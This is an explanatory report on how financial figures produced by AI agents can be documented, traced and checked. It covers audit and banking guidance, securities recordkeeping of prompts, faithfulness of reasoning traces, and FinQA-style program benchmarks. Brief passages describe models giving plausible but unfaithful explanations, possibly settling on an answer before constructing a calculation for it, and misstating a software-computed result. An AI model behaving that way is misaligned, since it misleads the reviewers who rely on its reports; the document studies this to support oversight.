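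In *AI in audit* (2025), Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), suggests what a team might record when it uses an AI tool for an audit procedure. Its suggestions include the versions of the tool and the model, the data or prompts the team entered, how the team made sure the inputs were complete and accurate, and how it used the output. This is advice, and the FRC will still judge firms only against its auditing and quality-management standards.

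The FRC also says that a team may need to document less about a tool if it checks all of the tool's output against the cited sources. By the same reasoning, it would matter much less which model suggested a growth rate once an auditor has found both revenue figures in the 10-K and repeated the division. The FRC warns that too much documentation can take time away from work that would improve the audit more.

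A second document, the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), advises the technical teams that build these tools. For accuracy, it recommends passing calculations to a computational tool instead of having the language model do them. A developer who follows this advice can also store the instruction to the tool and its result, which together are close to a reasoning program. The guidance also suggests requiring agents to record their goal, current state and main intermediate outputs, because a small error in one step can grow in later ones.

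In one FRC example, a tool summarizes board minutes. The software splits the minutes into labeled segments before the model reads them, so that each statement in the summary can cite a fixed label. The auditor still has to read the minutes, because the firm in the example doubts that current models are consistent enough for the auditor to rely on the summary alone. A developer could label the cells of a financial table in the same way, but would need to test whether agents cite the right cells.

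### Following a bank exposure back to its sources

When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, many large banks could not quickly work out how much it owed them, because the data was spread across many systems. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, responded in 2013 with BCBS 239, a set of principles on collecting and reporting risk data. The principles first applied to banks whose failure could endanger the financial system. They cover, among other things, whether a bank can produce accurate and complete figures on time, including during a crisis.

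To show that such a figure is right, a bank needs data lineage, which the Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) describes as the traceability of data from its origin to its final use. Suppose a bank's risk report shows an exposure of $500 million to the Northfield group, an invented set of companies under common ownership. The total might come from four systems:

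| Part of the exposure | Amount in the source system | Conversion | Amount in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan in the US loan system | $300 million | None | $300 million |
| Loan in the British subsidiary's system | £80 million | $1.25 per pound | $100 million |
| Unused credit line in the commitments system | $80 million | Bank assumes Northfield will draw half | $40 million |
| Derivatives in the trading system | $60 million | None | $60 million |

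A reviewer starts at the $500 million and finds the four amounts that the reporting software added together. For the British loan, the reviewer then finds the exchange rate, including its date and supplier, and the £80 million record in the subsidiary's system. The reviewer can compare that record with the signed loan agreement. For the credit line, the reviewer also has to find out who assumed that Northfield would draw half, since no source system can confirm that assumption.

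This method cannot find a loan that the report left out. Suppose Northfield bought another company last month, and that company owes the bank $70 million. If nobody has updated the list of companies in the group, the report still shows $500 million and all four amounts trace back correctly, although the real exposure is $570 million. To find the missing loan, a reviewer has to start from all the loans in the source systems and check that each one reached the right total.

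Banks still struggle with lineage thirteen years after the principles appeared. The Basel Committee attributes this to old systems, scattered data and data paths that keep changing. Mapping those paths is also expensive, and suitable software can be hard to find. The committee says AI could help banks combine risk data, but adoption is at an early stage and the results depend on data quality.

An agent that divides the $500 million exposure in the risk report by the bank's capital adds another step to this chain. Its trace may show the report, the page and the division. If the bank does not have lineage for the exposure, a reviewer can follow the trace back only as far as the report.

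BCBS 239 does not bind banks directly, because the Basel Committee has no power to make law. The force of the principles depends on how each country's supervisors apply them. The 2026 newsletter is explicitly informational and sets no new expectations.

### Whether securities firms must keep prompts

American securities firms have stricter duties, but most concern particular types of record. SEC Rule 17a-3 lists the records that broker-dealers must create, and Rule 17a-4 lists those they must preserve. Under Rule 17a-4, a firm must keep communications it sends or receives "relating to its business as such", including internal memoranda, for three years. Rule 204-2 covers investment advisers, who must keep records for at least five years, according to InvestmentNews' *AI gives reason for advisors to keep client records longer* (2026).

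Two rules deal with figures more directly. Rule 204-2(a)(16) requires an adviser that presents investment performance to clients to keep the working papers needed to show how it calculated the return. This is a legal duty to keep a calculation trace, but only for performance figures. FINRA's Rule 2210 requires broker-dealers to keep information about the source of any statistical table or chart in their marketing material. Both rules apply whether or not AI produced the figures.

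Neither the SEC nor FINRA has decided whether an employee's exchange with an AI system is itself a record. Diamond and Sheridan, in *AI Prompts and Responses*, imagine a compliance officer who has ChatGPT write a supervisory procedure and does not save the conversation. In their example, the procedure is defective, and FINRA accuses the firm of failing to keep records.

The firm could argue that communication takes place between people, and that typing a prompt is more like searching a database or telling a spreadsheet to calculate something, which firms do not generally treat as communications. It could also argue that a compliance procedure is not part of its "business as such", which might mean only trading securities. But this second argument is now weaker. Diamond and Sheridan cite a February 2026 decision in which a federal court in Illinois rejected a similar argument from Arete Wealth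 Management about text messages on compliance matters.

There are also good arguments for keeping the exchange. A prompt goes to an outside company whose staff may read it, and the exchange looks like correspondence. FINRA already treats messages that a firm's chatbot sends to the public as the firm's own communications, though this does not settle how an employee's private work should be treated. Diamond and Sheridan also argue, based on the purpose of the rules, that if a firm can delete the exchange, its staff can hide how they reached a decision, including any shortcuts they took.

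The comparison with a spreadsheet is hard to rebut for a growth rate, because "Divide the increase by last year's revenue" is an instruction to calculate, even in plain English. The intermediate steps look even less like communications, since an agent's database query or stored formula may never pass between two people. The argument from purpose is strongest for these steps because they best show how the agent reached the figure, but the rule doesn't necessarily cover a record just because it is useful. If an employee emails the 12% to a client, the firm must normally keep the email, but it is much less certain that the firm must also keep the steps behind the figure.

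Commentators have read FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026 differently. Shumaker (2026), a law firm, wrote that the report highlights the importance of logging prompts and outputs and keeping audit trails of AI agents' actions. Archive Intel, an archiving vendor, traced the point about prompts to a single sentence on practices that firms "may want to consider". Archive Intel's narrow reading is more persuasive because the vendor has a commercial reason to prefer the broad one. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms Use of GenAI*, took a position between the two, noting that retention can depend on who receives an output and how widely the firm distributes it.

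Whether an AI prompt is a communication was still an open question in the summer of 2026. Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) told firms in July that regulators had not decided. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reported in August on a panel of lawyers, compliance executives and technology suppliers, who said existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. That is right for a client email, but it does not settle the question for prompts.

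Diamond and Sheridan doubt that the SEC's current leadership would seek large penalties over missing prompts. They still advise cautious firms to restrict staff to approved AI systems that save prompts and responses. A later administration might enforce the rules more strictly, and a firm cannot recover exchanges it has deleted.

### A file for one growth rate

Suppose the 12% growth rate is part of an audit of a US public company. The agent's reasoning program is subtract(1400, 1250), divide(#0, 1250). The table lists what a complete file would contain and whether the program supplies it. "Required" means AS 1215 explicitly requires the item, and "inferred" means the item follows, more or less strongly, from a general duty.

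| Item | Entry for the 12% | In the program? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source document | The company's 10-K | No | Required |
| Document version | Original or amended filing, with its date | No | Inferred |
| Location of each input | Page and line, or XBRL tag | No | Inferred |
| Input values | 1,250 and 1,400 | Yes | Inferred |
| Formula | Increase divided by last year's revenue | Yes | Inferred |
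| Units and binding | Millions of dollars, whole company, two named fiscal years | No | Inferred |
| Software and model version | Release of the agent and name of the model | No | Inferred |
| Who did the work, and when | Auditor who ran the agent, with the date | No | Required |
| Reviewer and date | Name and date of review | No | Required |
| Conclusion | What the figure showed about reported sales | No | Required |

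These requirements have legal force because the SEC approves the PCAOB's standards and the PCAOB can fine auditors who break them. In those standards, "must" marks an unconditional duty, and it applies to recording the names, dates and conclusion. The requirement to record the source uses "should", so an auditor can depart from it only by showing that another approach achieved the same purpose.

The inference is strongest for the formula and the inputs. AS 1215 does not mention formulas, but an auditor must document the procedure, and an outsider can hardly understand a calculation without knowing which number the agent divided by which. Units and binding are nearly as important because the program contains only bare numbers.

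Recording an exact location is more useful for some figures than for others. Anyone with accounting experience can find total revenue in a 10-K without a page number, but might need one to find a segment's revenue in a long note. The document's version matters when a company revises its past results. If last year's filing reported revenue of 1,270, this year's filing revises that figure to 1,250, and this year's revenue is 1,400, the growth rate is 10.2% or 12%, depending on which filing the agent used for last year's revenue.

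Recording the model version has the weakest basis. The FRC suggests it, but the version would not help anyone check the 12%. It would help if the audit firm later learned that one version often misread tables, because the firm could then find the other figures that version produced.

Outside an audit, the requirements for these items differ. A bank that puts the 12% in a risk report is subject to supervisory expectations rather than AS 1215. A broker-dealer that prints the figure in a chart for customers must keep the chart and information about its source, but a duty to keep the formula would have to be inferred. If the 12% were instead an adviser's advertised portfolio return, the law would require the adviser to keep the calculation.

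## What a calculation trace can and cannot establish

A complete file for a growth rate shows how it was calculated, but the figure can still be wrong. The 12% is right only if it meets four conditions.

| Condition | How the growth rate could fail it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs are the right ones | The 1,250 is one division's revenue, not the whole company's | Open the filing and confirm what each number measures |
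| The formula suits the question | The agent divides by this year's revenue | Compare the formula with what the user asked |
| The arithmetic is correct | The agent writes that 150 divided by 1,250 is 15% | Run the program again |
| Nothing relevant is missing | The agent ignores a company bought during the year | Search the filing for facts that the trace does not contain |

Running the stored program again can verify only the arithmetic, because a second run repeats any mistake in the inputs or the formula. A reviewer needs access to the source to check the inputs, and some knowledge of accounting and of what the user wanted to know to check the formula.

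Omissions are harder to find because the trace has no line for a reviewer to question. Suppose $100 million of the $150 million increase came from a rival the company bought during the year. If the user wanted to know how fast the existing business grew, the answer is 50 divided by 1,250, or 4%. A reviewer who reads only the program sees two correct revenue figures and a suitable formula for total growth. To find the omission, the reviewer has to start from the source documents, as with the loan missing from the Northfield exposure.

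Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, sorts spreadsheet errors into similar categories. Mechanical errors include typing slips and pointing to the wrong cell. Logic errors come from bad mathematics or a poor grasp of the subject, and omission errors are failures to include something necessary. In one experiment, 45% of the errors were logic errors, 31% were omissions and 23% were mechanical. Recalculating the sheets would not have exposed any of these errors, because spreadsheet software does its arithmetic correctly.

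### What each check removes from 1,000 answers

Suppose an agent calculates 1,000 growth rates and gets 100 wrong. Of those errors, 50 come from wrong inputs, 30 from the wrong formula and 20 from arithmetic. These numbers are invented, but audits of real agents have found that wrong inputs are common. A firm reruns every program, then has people review the inputs and then the formulas. Each review catches four in five of the errors it looks for.

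| Checks | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Re-execution | 80 | 980 | 8.2% |
| Re-execution and input review | 40 | 940 | 4.3% |
| Re-execution, input review and formula review | 16 | 916 | 1.7% |

Re-execution takes almost no effort, but it removes only 20 of the 100 errors. The two reviews remove 64. A trace makes these reviews much easier because the reviewer can see which numbers and formula to check, but someone still has to do the checking. If nobody reads the traces, the firm's error rate falls only from 10% to 8.2%.

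The calculation assumes that each wrong answer contains one error, that the firm discards the answers it rejects, and that reviewers never reject a right answer. It also assumes that the checks are independent, so that a reviewer is no more likely to miss an error because the agent or another reviewer missed it. None of the 100 errors is an omission.

Catching four in five errors is optimistic for one person. Panko reports an average of 60% across nine experiments on spreadsheet inspection, with more than 1,000 participants. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), an earlier literature review, put the rate at around 80% for teams of professional programmers who went through code line by line. At a 60% detection rate, the two reviews would leave 32 wrong answers among 932, or 3.4%, about twice the share in the table. Reviewers might do better with a two-step growth rate than with a large spreadsheet.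 They would probably do worse with omissions. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports that people detect these much less often than other errors. If reviewers caught four in five of the other errors, but another 20 of the 1,000 answers had omissions that no check caught, the final share of wrong answers would be 3.9% instead of 1.7%.

Automatic checks may not fill the gap. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), people working unaided found 54 of 97 errors, while two programs that scan spreadsheets for suspicious formulas found almost none. A mistake in planning a calculation can leave nothing in the spreadsheet for software to detect.

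False rejections mainly waste time. If the input reviewers also reject 5% of the 900 right answers, they discard 45 right answers along with 40 wrong ones. The final share of wrong answers rises only from 1.7% to 1.8%, but more than half of the reviewers' objections are mistaken, so staff may start to ignore them.

A lack of independence weakens review more. Suppose the firm replaces its human reviewers with a second copy of the same language model, which misreads the same tables and catches only one error in five. The two reviews then leave 64 wrong answers among 964, or 6.6%. Adding reviewers also helps less if they are not independent. After one input review, 10 of the 50 input errors remain. A second, independent reviewer would reduce them to two, but a reviewer who overlooks the same errors as the first would leave all 10.

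### Faithfulness and executed programs

These checks examine the calculation in the trace, so they help only if the trace shows where the answer came from. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's output, and distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

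Suppose a model reaches 10.7% by dividing the increase in revenue by this year's revenue. An explanation that shows this division is faithful, and an accountant can see the mistake. An explanation that shows division by last year's revenue is more plausible but unfaithful, and it hides the mistake.

People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. They would have to understand the model already, and then, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random ordinary words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg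 also want researchers to measure faithfulness by degree, because explanations simplify what the model did and nearly every method would fail a strict test.

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) avoids much of this difficulty by dividing the work into two stages. In the translation stage, a language model turns the question into a program with comments in plain English. In the problem-solving stage, ordinary software, such as a Python interpreter, runs the program and returns the answer. The program is faithful by construction because running it produces the answer. Changing the last 1,250 in the growth program to 1,400, for example, changes the answer from 12% to 10.7%.

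When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning may influence the answer, but nothing forces the answer to follow from it. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a boy with 13 Lego sets who sells some for $15 each, buys eight video games for $20 each and has $5 left. He has two sets left. The model correctly calculates that all 13 sets would sell for $195 and that the games cost $160. It then adds the $5 to the $195, gets $200, and answers that he has no sets left, although none of its steps produces that zero. The written reasoning of models that reason at length before answering is generally more faithful but still not entirely so, according to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025).

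If a language model writes a program but no software runs it, the number given with the program may not be the program's result. In one test, Lyu and colleagues had the model write the program and then state the result itself, instead of having software run it. Accuracy on a set of grade-school mathematics problems fell by about 51 percentage points. The model was OpenAI's Codex, which is long out of date, and current models are much better at arithmetic. But a firm that stores programs should still make sure that the figure it shows users is the one the software returned.

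The guarantee also does not cover the text around the program. Comments do not run, so a comment can be wrong without affecting the result, for example by mentioning last year's revenue above a line that divides by this year's. An agent also usually reports the result in a sentence, where a language model could write 21% even though the software returned 12%. A simple automatic comparison would catch the wrong figure, but not the misleading comment.

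A more serious limit is that nobody can see why the model wrote that program. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation stage "is still opaque". A program that divides by 1,400 may come from a misunderstanding of growth or from a misread column heading. The model might also have settled on 10.7% first and then found a calculation that gives it. A reviewer can reject the figure without knowing the reason, but would need to know it to predict which of the agent's other figures have the same fault.

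*Logic-LM* (2023) describes a similar system for logic problems that guarantees faithful reasoning only if the model has formulated the problem correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition does not require this condition. A program that solves the wrong problem is still an accurate record of how the system calculated its answer, and a reviewer can use it to find the mistake.

### The case for relying on results

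People trust thermometers and pocket calculators without examining how they work, because these devices have a good record. Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies this view to computer simulations, and *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends it to machine learning. On Durán's account, a person can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without being able to follow how it works, provided the algorithm gives true outputs most of the time.

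For financial figures, the argument would be that an agent that gets 990 out of 1,000 answers right on a good test deserves trust on the next question. Testing has advantages over reading traces. Comparing an agent's answers with reference answers can reveal wrong inputs, unsuitable formulas and omissions, as long as the reference answers don't contain the same mistakes. It also measures how the whole system performs, while a reviewer might miss an error in a neat trace. If reading traces takes a firm hundreds of hours, the firm might do better to use that time to test and improve the agent.

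But Durán does not think a high score is enough. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photos to classify people as criminals or non-criminals, and reported accuracy of about 95%. Durán argues that facial traits cannot justify believing that someone is a criminal, however well the network sorted the photos. He also argues that transparency would not help, because the network's inner workings would show only how it sorted them. He looks instead to evidence from outside the algorithm, such as whether its developers followed sound scientific methods. For simulations, Durán and Formanek list verification and validation, robustness analysis, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge as sources of reliability.

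An expert who assessed a financial agent on these grounds would probably want to see some of its calculations. The objection to traces is therefore a stronger argument against reading every trace than against storing them, since each calculation is short and the software already has it.

### Rare errors

Testing can show that an agent is usually right, but it takes many tests to show that errors are very rare. If the error rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is wrong, a firm therefore needs about 3,000 correct answers in a row, and for one in 10,000 it needs about 30,000. Someone has to work out a reference answer for each test question.

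Fixing errors as they appear brings diminishing returns. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a command and control system whose developers tried to repair each fault they found. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so later repairs tend to remove faults that cause failures less often.

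Littlewood and Strigini wrote about systems such as aircraft controls, where the target can be less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli similarly conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish the failure rates that life-critical software needs. Most financial work needs far less reliability, and a few thousand tests may be enough for routine figures.

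An agent can score well on a test even if it consistently fails on unusual cases. Suppose one filing in 500 covers a nine-month period because the company changed its financial year, and the agent always compares those nine months with the previous twelve. A test of 1,000 filings would include about two such cases, so the agent could get both wrong and still score 99.8%. A user who asks about one of these companies would get a wrong answer every time. If the trace records the period of each input, a reviewer can notice the mismatch the first time it happens.

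### Errors that runs share

Comparing answers across runs is an easier substitute for testing because it requires no reference answers. A firm can put the same question to an agent several times, or to several different models, and accept the most common answer. Researchers call the single-model version self-consistency. Both versions work well when wrong runs rarely give the same answer.

Software engineers tried this idea long before language models. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two universities to write 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work. They ran all the programs on a million test cases in 1984. Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But several programs failed on the same case far more often than independent errors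 would explain, and in some cases eight failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately would still make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cheap AI-written code has revived interest in the method.

Language models share errors too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers per question in each run. On the science questions, when at least 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Using different models may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of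 questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

Longer reasoning can make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so Althoubi did not find that voting among a model's repeated answers became less useful overall.

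Many of these experiments used multiple-choice questions, where wrong answers often match because there are few options. Financial figures are open-ended, and Althoubi found fewer matching errors on open-ended mathematics. But a financial table often has only two or three plausible denominators, and five runs that misread "growth" the same way will all return 10.7%. Voting would probably be better at catching random arithmetic slips than shared misreadings, but re-execution already catches those slips with much less computation.

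To judge how much weight to give agreement between runs, a firm needs to know where each run got its inputs, which a trace can show. If five runs return 12% but all copied 1,250 from the same cell, their agreement is little evidence that the cell was the right one. A copying error is less likely when runs agree after using different sources, such as the XBRL tag and the printed income statement.

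### Live use without reference answers

Live questions normally have no reference answer, because a user who already had the figure would not need the agent. The firm therefore has to assume that the agent does about as well on live questions as it did on the test. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability in one environment does not reveal its reliability in another. An agent tested on the annual reports of large American companies may do worse on those of small foreign companies that follow different accounting rules. Grote similarly argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI matters partly because it can undermine confidence that a system will work beyond the cases used to test it.

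A firm can keep testing after launch by having staff work out the right answers for a random sample of 300 from every 10,000 live figures. If six are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, although with a sample of that size the true rate could easily be 1% or 4%. This is a good way to notice that an agent has become less accurate. But at a 2% error rate, about 200 of the 10,000 figures are wrong, and the sample has identified only six of them.

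The staff who work out the right answers also have to find inputs and choose a formula, so they produce their own calculation traces. When their figure differs from the agent's, they need the agent's trace to find out why. In the Caterpillar case, comparing only the final answers would have shown the disagreement but not its cause, which was the choice of denominator.

A tested error rate is enough for some uses. An analyst who ranks 10,000 companies by growth to choose 50 for closer study can probably tolerate an error rate of 2%, or 200 wrong figures, because the closer study should expose the ones that matter. But a loan officer who relies on a single growth rate needs to know whether that figure is right, which the error rate doesn't show.

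## Benchmarks that score the program as well as the answer

An ordinary benchmark only checks a system's answer against a reference answer. FinQA, a dataset that Chen and colleagues released in 2021, also compares the system's reasoning program with one written by a finance professional. They wanted this comparison because applications in finance "pose much higher requirements of explainability and transparency". Researchers still use FinQA's questions, but most of their recent evaluations do not score the programs.

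### Questions that come with programs

Chen and colleagues hired eleven US finance professionals through a freelance site and paid them about $2 a question. The annotators worked from single pages of earnings reports that S&P 500 companies published between 1999 and 2019, and could write up to two questions per page. For each question they wrote a program of at most five steps and marked the sentences and table rows containing the facts it used. They produced 8,281 questions about 2,789 pages.

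Six of the ten permitted operations work on individual numbers: add, subtract, multiply, divide, exp (which raises a number to a power) and greater (which tests whether one number exceeds another). The other four, table-sum, table-average, table-max and table-min, work on a whole table row. Of the programs, 59% have one step, 33% have two and 8% have three or more. One of the longer programs calculates how the number of employee shares that vested at Garmin changed from 2005 to 2006. The text gives the total value of vested shares in each year and the table gives a value per option, so the program divides the total by the value per option for each year and then subtracts one result from the other.

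FinQA leaves out some of the difficulty of working with real filings. Chen and colleagues dropped pages with more than one table, as well as tables with over 20 rows or a complicated layout. A system tested on FinQA also starts from the page that contains the answer, so it does not have to choose among similar totals in a full annual report.

### Two scores for one program

Execution accuracy is the share of questions on which running the program gives the reference answer. Program accuracy is the share on which the program is mathematically equivalent to the reference program. To test for equivalence, the scorer replaces the numbers in both programs with symbols and compares the resulting formulas. The order of the steps therefore doesn't matter. These two programs count as the same:

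- add(a1, a2), add(a3, a4), subtract(#0, #1)
- add(a4, a3), add(a1, a2), subtract(#1, #0)

A growth program that divides by the wrong year's revenue fails on both scores.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that execution accuracy tends to be too high, because a system sometimes reaches the right answer by chance, and that program accuracy tends to be too low, because some questions have several correct programs. Suppose a question asks for a company's revenue growth, and the table shows revenue of 900 and 500 for its two segments and a total of 1,400. One program takes the total from the table and another adds the segments. Both give the right growth rate, but they use different symbols, so the scorer rejects whichever one the annotator did not write.

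The formal definition of the task does allow for alternatives. Given the text E, the table T and the question Q, the probability that a system reaches the answer A is a sum over all the correct programs G_i:

P(A | T, E, Q) = Σ P(G_i | T, E, Q)

Program accuracy compares a system's program with only one reference program, though others may also be correct. If the reference answers are right, the system's true performance should lie between its program accuracy and its answer accuracy.

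### A right answer from a shortcut

One of the errors that Chen and colleagues analyze shows why they wanted to score programs. The question asks for the percentage change in the total fair value of a company's non-vested shares from 2009 to 2010. The company had 762 such shares in 2009 and 713 in 2010, and the value per share was 42 in both years. The reference program multiplies shares by value for each year and then calculates the change:

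multiply(762, 42), multiply(713, 42), subtract(#1, #0), divide(#2, #0)

The total falls from 32,004 to 29,946, a change of −6.43%. The system instead generated a program that ignores the value per share:

subtract(713, 762), divide(#0, 762)

This also gives −6.43%, because the 42 cancels out. If the value had risen to 45 in 2010, the total would have grown by 0.25% to 32,085, but the shortcut would still give −6.43%.

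Execution accuracy counts the shortcut as correct on the real data. Whether program accuracy does too depends on how the scorer assigns symbols. If every 42 gets the same symbol, the symbol cancels just as the number did, so the two programs are equivalent. If each table cell gets its own symbol, nothing cancels and the shortcut is marked wrong.

| Value per share in 2010 | Reference answer | Shortcut's answer | Execution accuracy | Program accuracy, one symbol per number | Program accuracy, one symbol per cell |
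|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (actual) | −6.43% | −6.43% | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| 45 (invented) | +0.25% | −6.43% | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The published definition does not cover the case where two cells contain the same number. Chen and colleagues list this case among their system's errors, so they evidently did not accept it as correct.

An analyst who noticed that the value per share had not changed could reasonably take the same shortcut. The program doesn't show whether the system noticed this or mistook a question about value for one about shares. But anyone who has the program can replace 42 with 45, run it again and see that it fails.

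### The first results

Chen and colleagues tested several systems on 1,147 questions they had set aside. Their best one, FinQANet, picked out three table rows or sentences and then generated a program from them. For comparison, two outside finance professionals answered a sample of 200 questions, as did non-expert crowd workers.

| Who or what answered | Execution accuracy | Program accuracy |
|---|---|---|
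| Finance experts | 91.16% | 87.49% |
| FinQANet, given the right rows and sentences | 70.00% | 68.76% |
| FinQANet | 61.24% | 58.86% |
| Crowd workers | 50.68% | 48.17% |
| Similar system that gave the answer without a program | 0.30% | – |

FinQANet's two scores differ by 2.38 percentage points, or about 27 questions. It answered those questions correctly with programs that did not match the reference, and we can't tell from the scores how many of the answers were lucky. The experts had a larger gap of 3.67 points, or about seven of their 200 questions. Experts probably seldom get the right answer by luck, so many of their rejected programs were likely valid alternatives. Scoring the program lowered the results only slightly, and FinQANet probably lost some of its points for valid programs too.

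The programs were much more useful for diagnosing errors. Chen and colleagues examined 50 of FinQANet's errors and attributed 15% to missing facts. About half of the rest came from a lack of financial knowledge. The others were mainly numerical reasoning errors, such as confusing millions with billions or matching a number to the wrong year.

Wang, Ju and colleagues (2022), in *A Numerical Reasoning Question Answering System with Fine-grained Retriever*, separated these causes further. When they gave FinQANet's program generator only the table cells whose numbers appear in the reference program, instead of whole rows, execution accuracy rose from 70.00% to 75.43%. Even with the right numbers, the system still got about a quarter of the answers wrong, so it must often have combined them incorrectly. Their own system, which chose among programs from several generators, reached 68.00% execution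 accuracy and 65.21% program accuracy on the public test.

### From ten operations to Python

TAT-QA (2021) has 16,552 questions about tables and text in financial reports. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (Shu, Liu and Xie, 2026) reports that some of these questions need arithmetic, while others need only a count or a phrase from the page. TAT-QA's standard score, F1, measures how much the words and numbers in an answer overlap with the reference answer, so it does not assess the calculation.

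ConvFinQA (2022) extends FinQA to 3,892 conversations. A user might ask for last year's revenue, then for this year's, and then ask "how much did it grow?" The system has to work out what "it" means and reuse the earlier figures.

Also in 2022, Wenhu Chen, one of FinQA's creators, and three colleagues introduced program-of-thought prompting. The user asks a general language model to write its reasoning as Python code, and ordinary software runs it. The model needs no special training and is not limited to FinQA's ten operations. It can also name its numbers, writing revenue_last_year = 1250 where FinQA's notation would show only 1,250. A reviewer can check that name against the filing, though the name, like a comment, can be wrong.

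The method produced large gains at first. The table compares execution accuracy on FinQA questions when systems answer directly, reason in writing, or write a program for software to run. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (Khatuya, Naidu and colleagues, 2025) collects the early results for OpenAI's Codex model. *GPT-3 Models are Few-Shot Financial Reasoners* (Salles de Padua, Qureshi and Karakaplan, 2023) tests a similar method, in which GPT-3 writes formulas for a separate calculator to run. It used only 20 questions per experiment, so its 50% accuracy represents ten correct answers.

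| System | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Program | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQANet and its direct-answer variant | 0.30% | – | 61.24% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-3 | 20% | – | 50% | Salles de Padua and colleagues |
| Codex | 25.60% | 40.40% | 64.50% | Khatuya and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.18% | 68.74% | 74.51% | Shu and colleagues |

The set-ups differ between rows, so scores can be reliably compared only within a row. The advantage of a program over a direct answer falls from 61 points for the 2021 system to 13 for DeepSeek-V3. Language models have become much better at arithmetic, and a program helps less when the model would have calculated correctly anyway.

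Shu and colleagues also counted errors by type. They compared a basic system with their full one, which searches for evidence repeatedly, writes Python and checks its own answers.

| Type of error | Basic system | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 208 | 25 |
| Wrong data extracted | 120 | 79 |
| Wrong formula or logic | 85 | 51 |
| Evidence spread over several tables | 76 | 77 |
| Misunderstood terms | 47 | 34 |
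| Total | 536 | 266 |

The paper credits Python with eliminating 88% of the arithmetic errors, which is probably an overestimate because the two systems differ in several other ways. Removing only the Python component from the full system lowered accuracy by 3.67 points, or about 42 questions, far fewer than the 183 arithmetic errors that disappeared. Still, most of the remaining errors concern which numbers to use and what to do with them, as one would expect if programs mainly fix arithmetic.

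### Longer calculations and the same blind spot

Programs still help a great deal when the calculation is long. Tang, E and colleagues (2025), in *FinanceReasoning*, built a benchmark of 2,238 questions, each with a reference solution in Python. They took 1,330 questions from four earlier datasets, including versions of FinQA and TAT-QA, and added 908 new ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the new questions from a library of financial formulas, and experts corrected them. The team sorted the questions by difficulty using the number of operators (o), lines of code (l) and pairs of parentheses (p) in the solution:

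difficulty = ln(max(o, 1)) + ln(max(l + p, 1))

On the 1,000 easiest questions, GPT-4o scored 86.8% with written reasoning and 88.1% with a program. On the 238 hardest, whose solutions average about ten operators, it scored 65.6% with written reasoning and 83.6% with a program. It also used fewer tokens on the hard questions when it wrote programs, about 54,000 compared with 173,000 for written reasoning. Programs improved accuracy less for models trained to reason at length, and one of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, did slightly worse with programs.

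One question shows why ten operations were not enough. A hedge fund starts with $120 million, earns 35%, and ends the year with $162 million. The manager takes 2% of that, or $3.24 million, and then an incentive fee of 20% of whatever remains above a hurdle of $126 million, which is the initial investment plus 5%. After the first fee, the fund has $158.76 million, which is $32.76 million above the hurdle, so the incentive fee is $6.55 million. After both fees, the investor's net return is $32.21 million.

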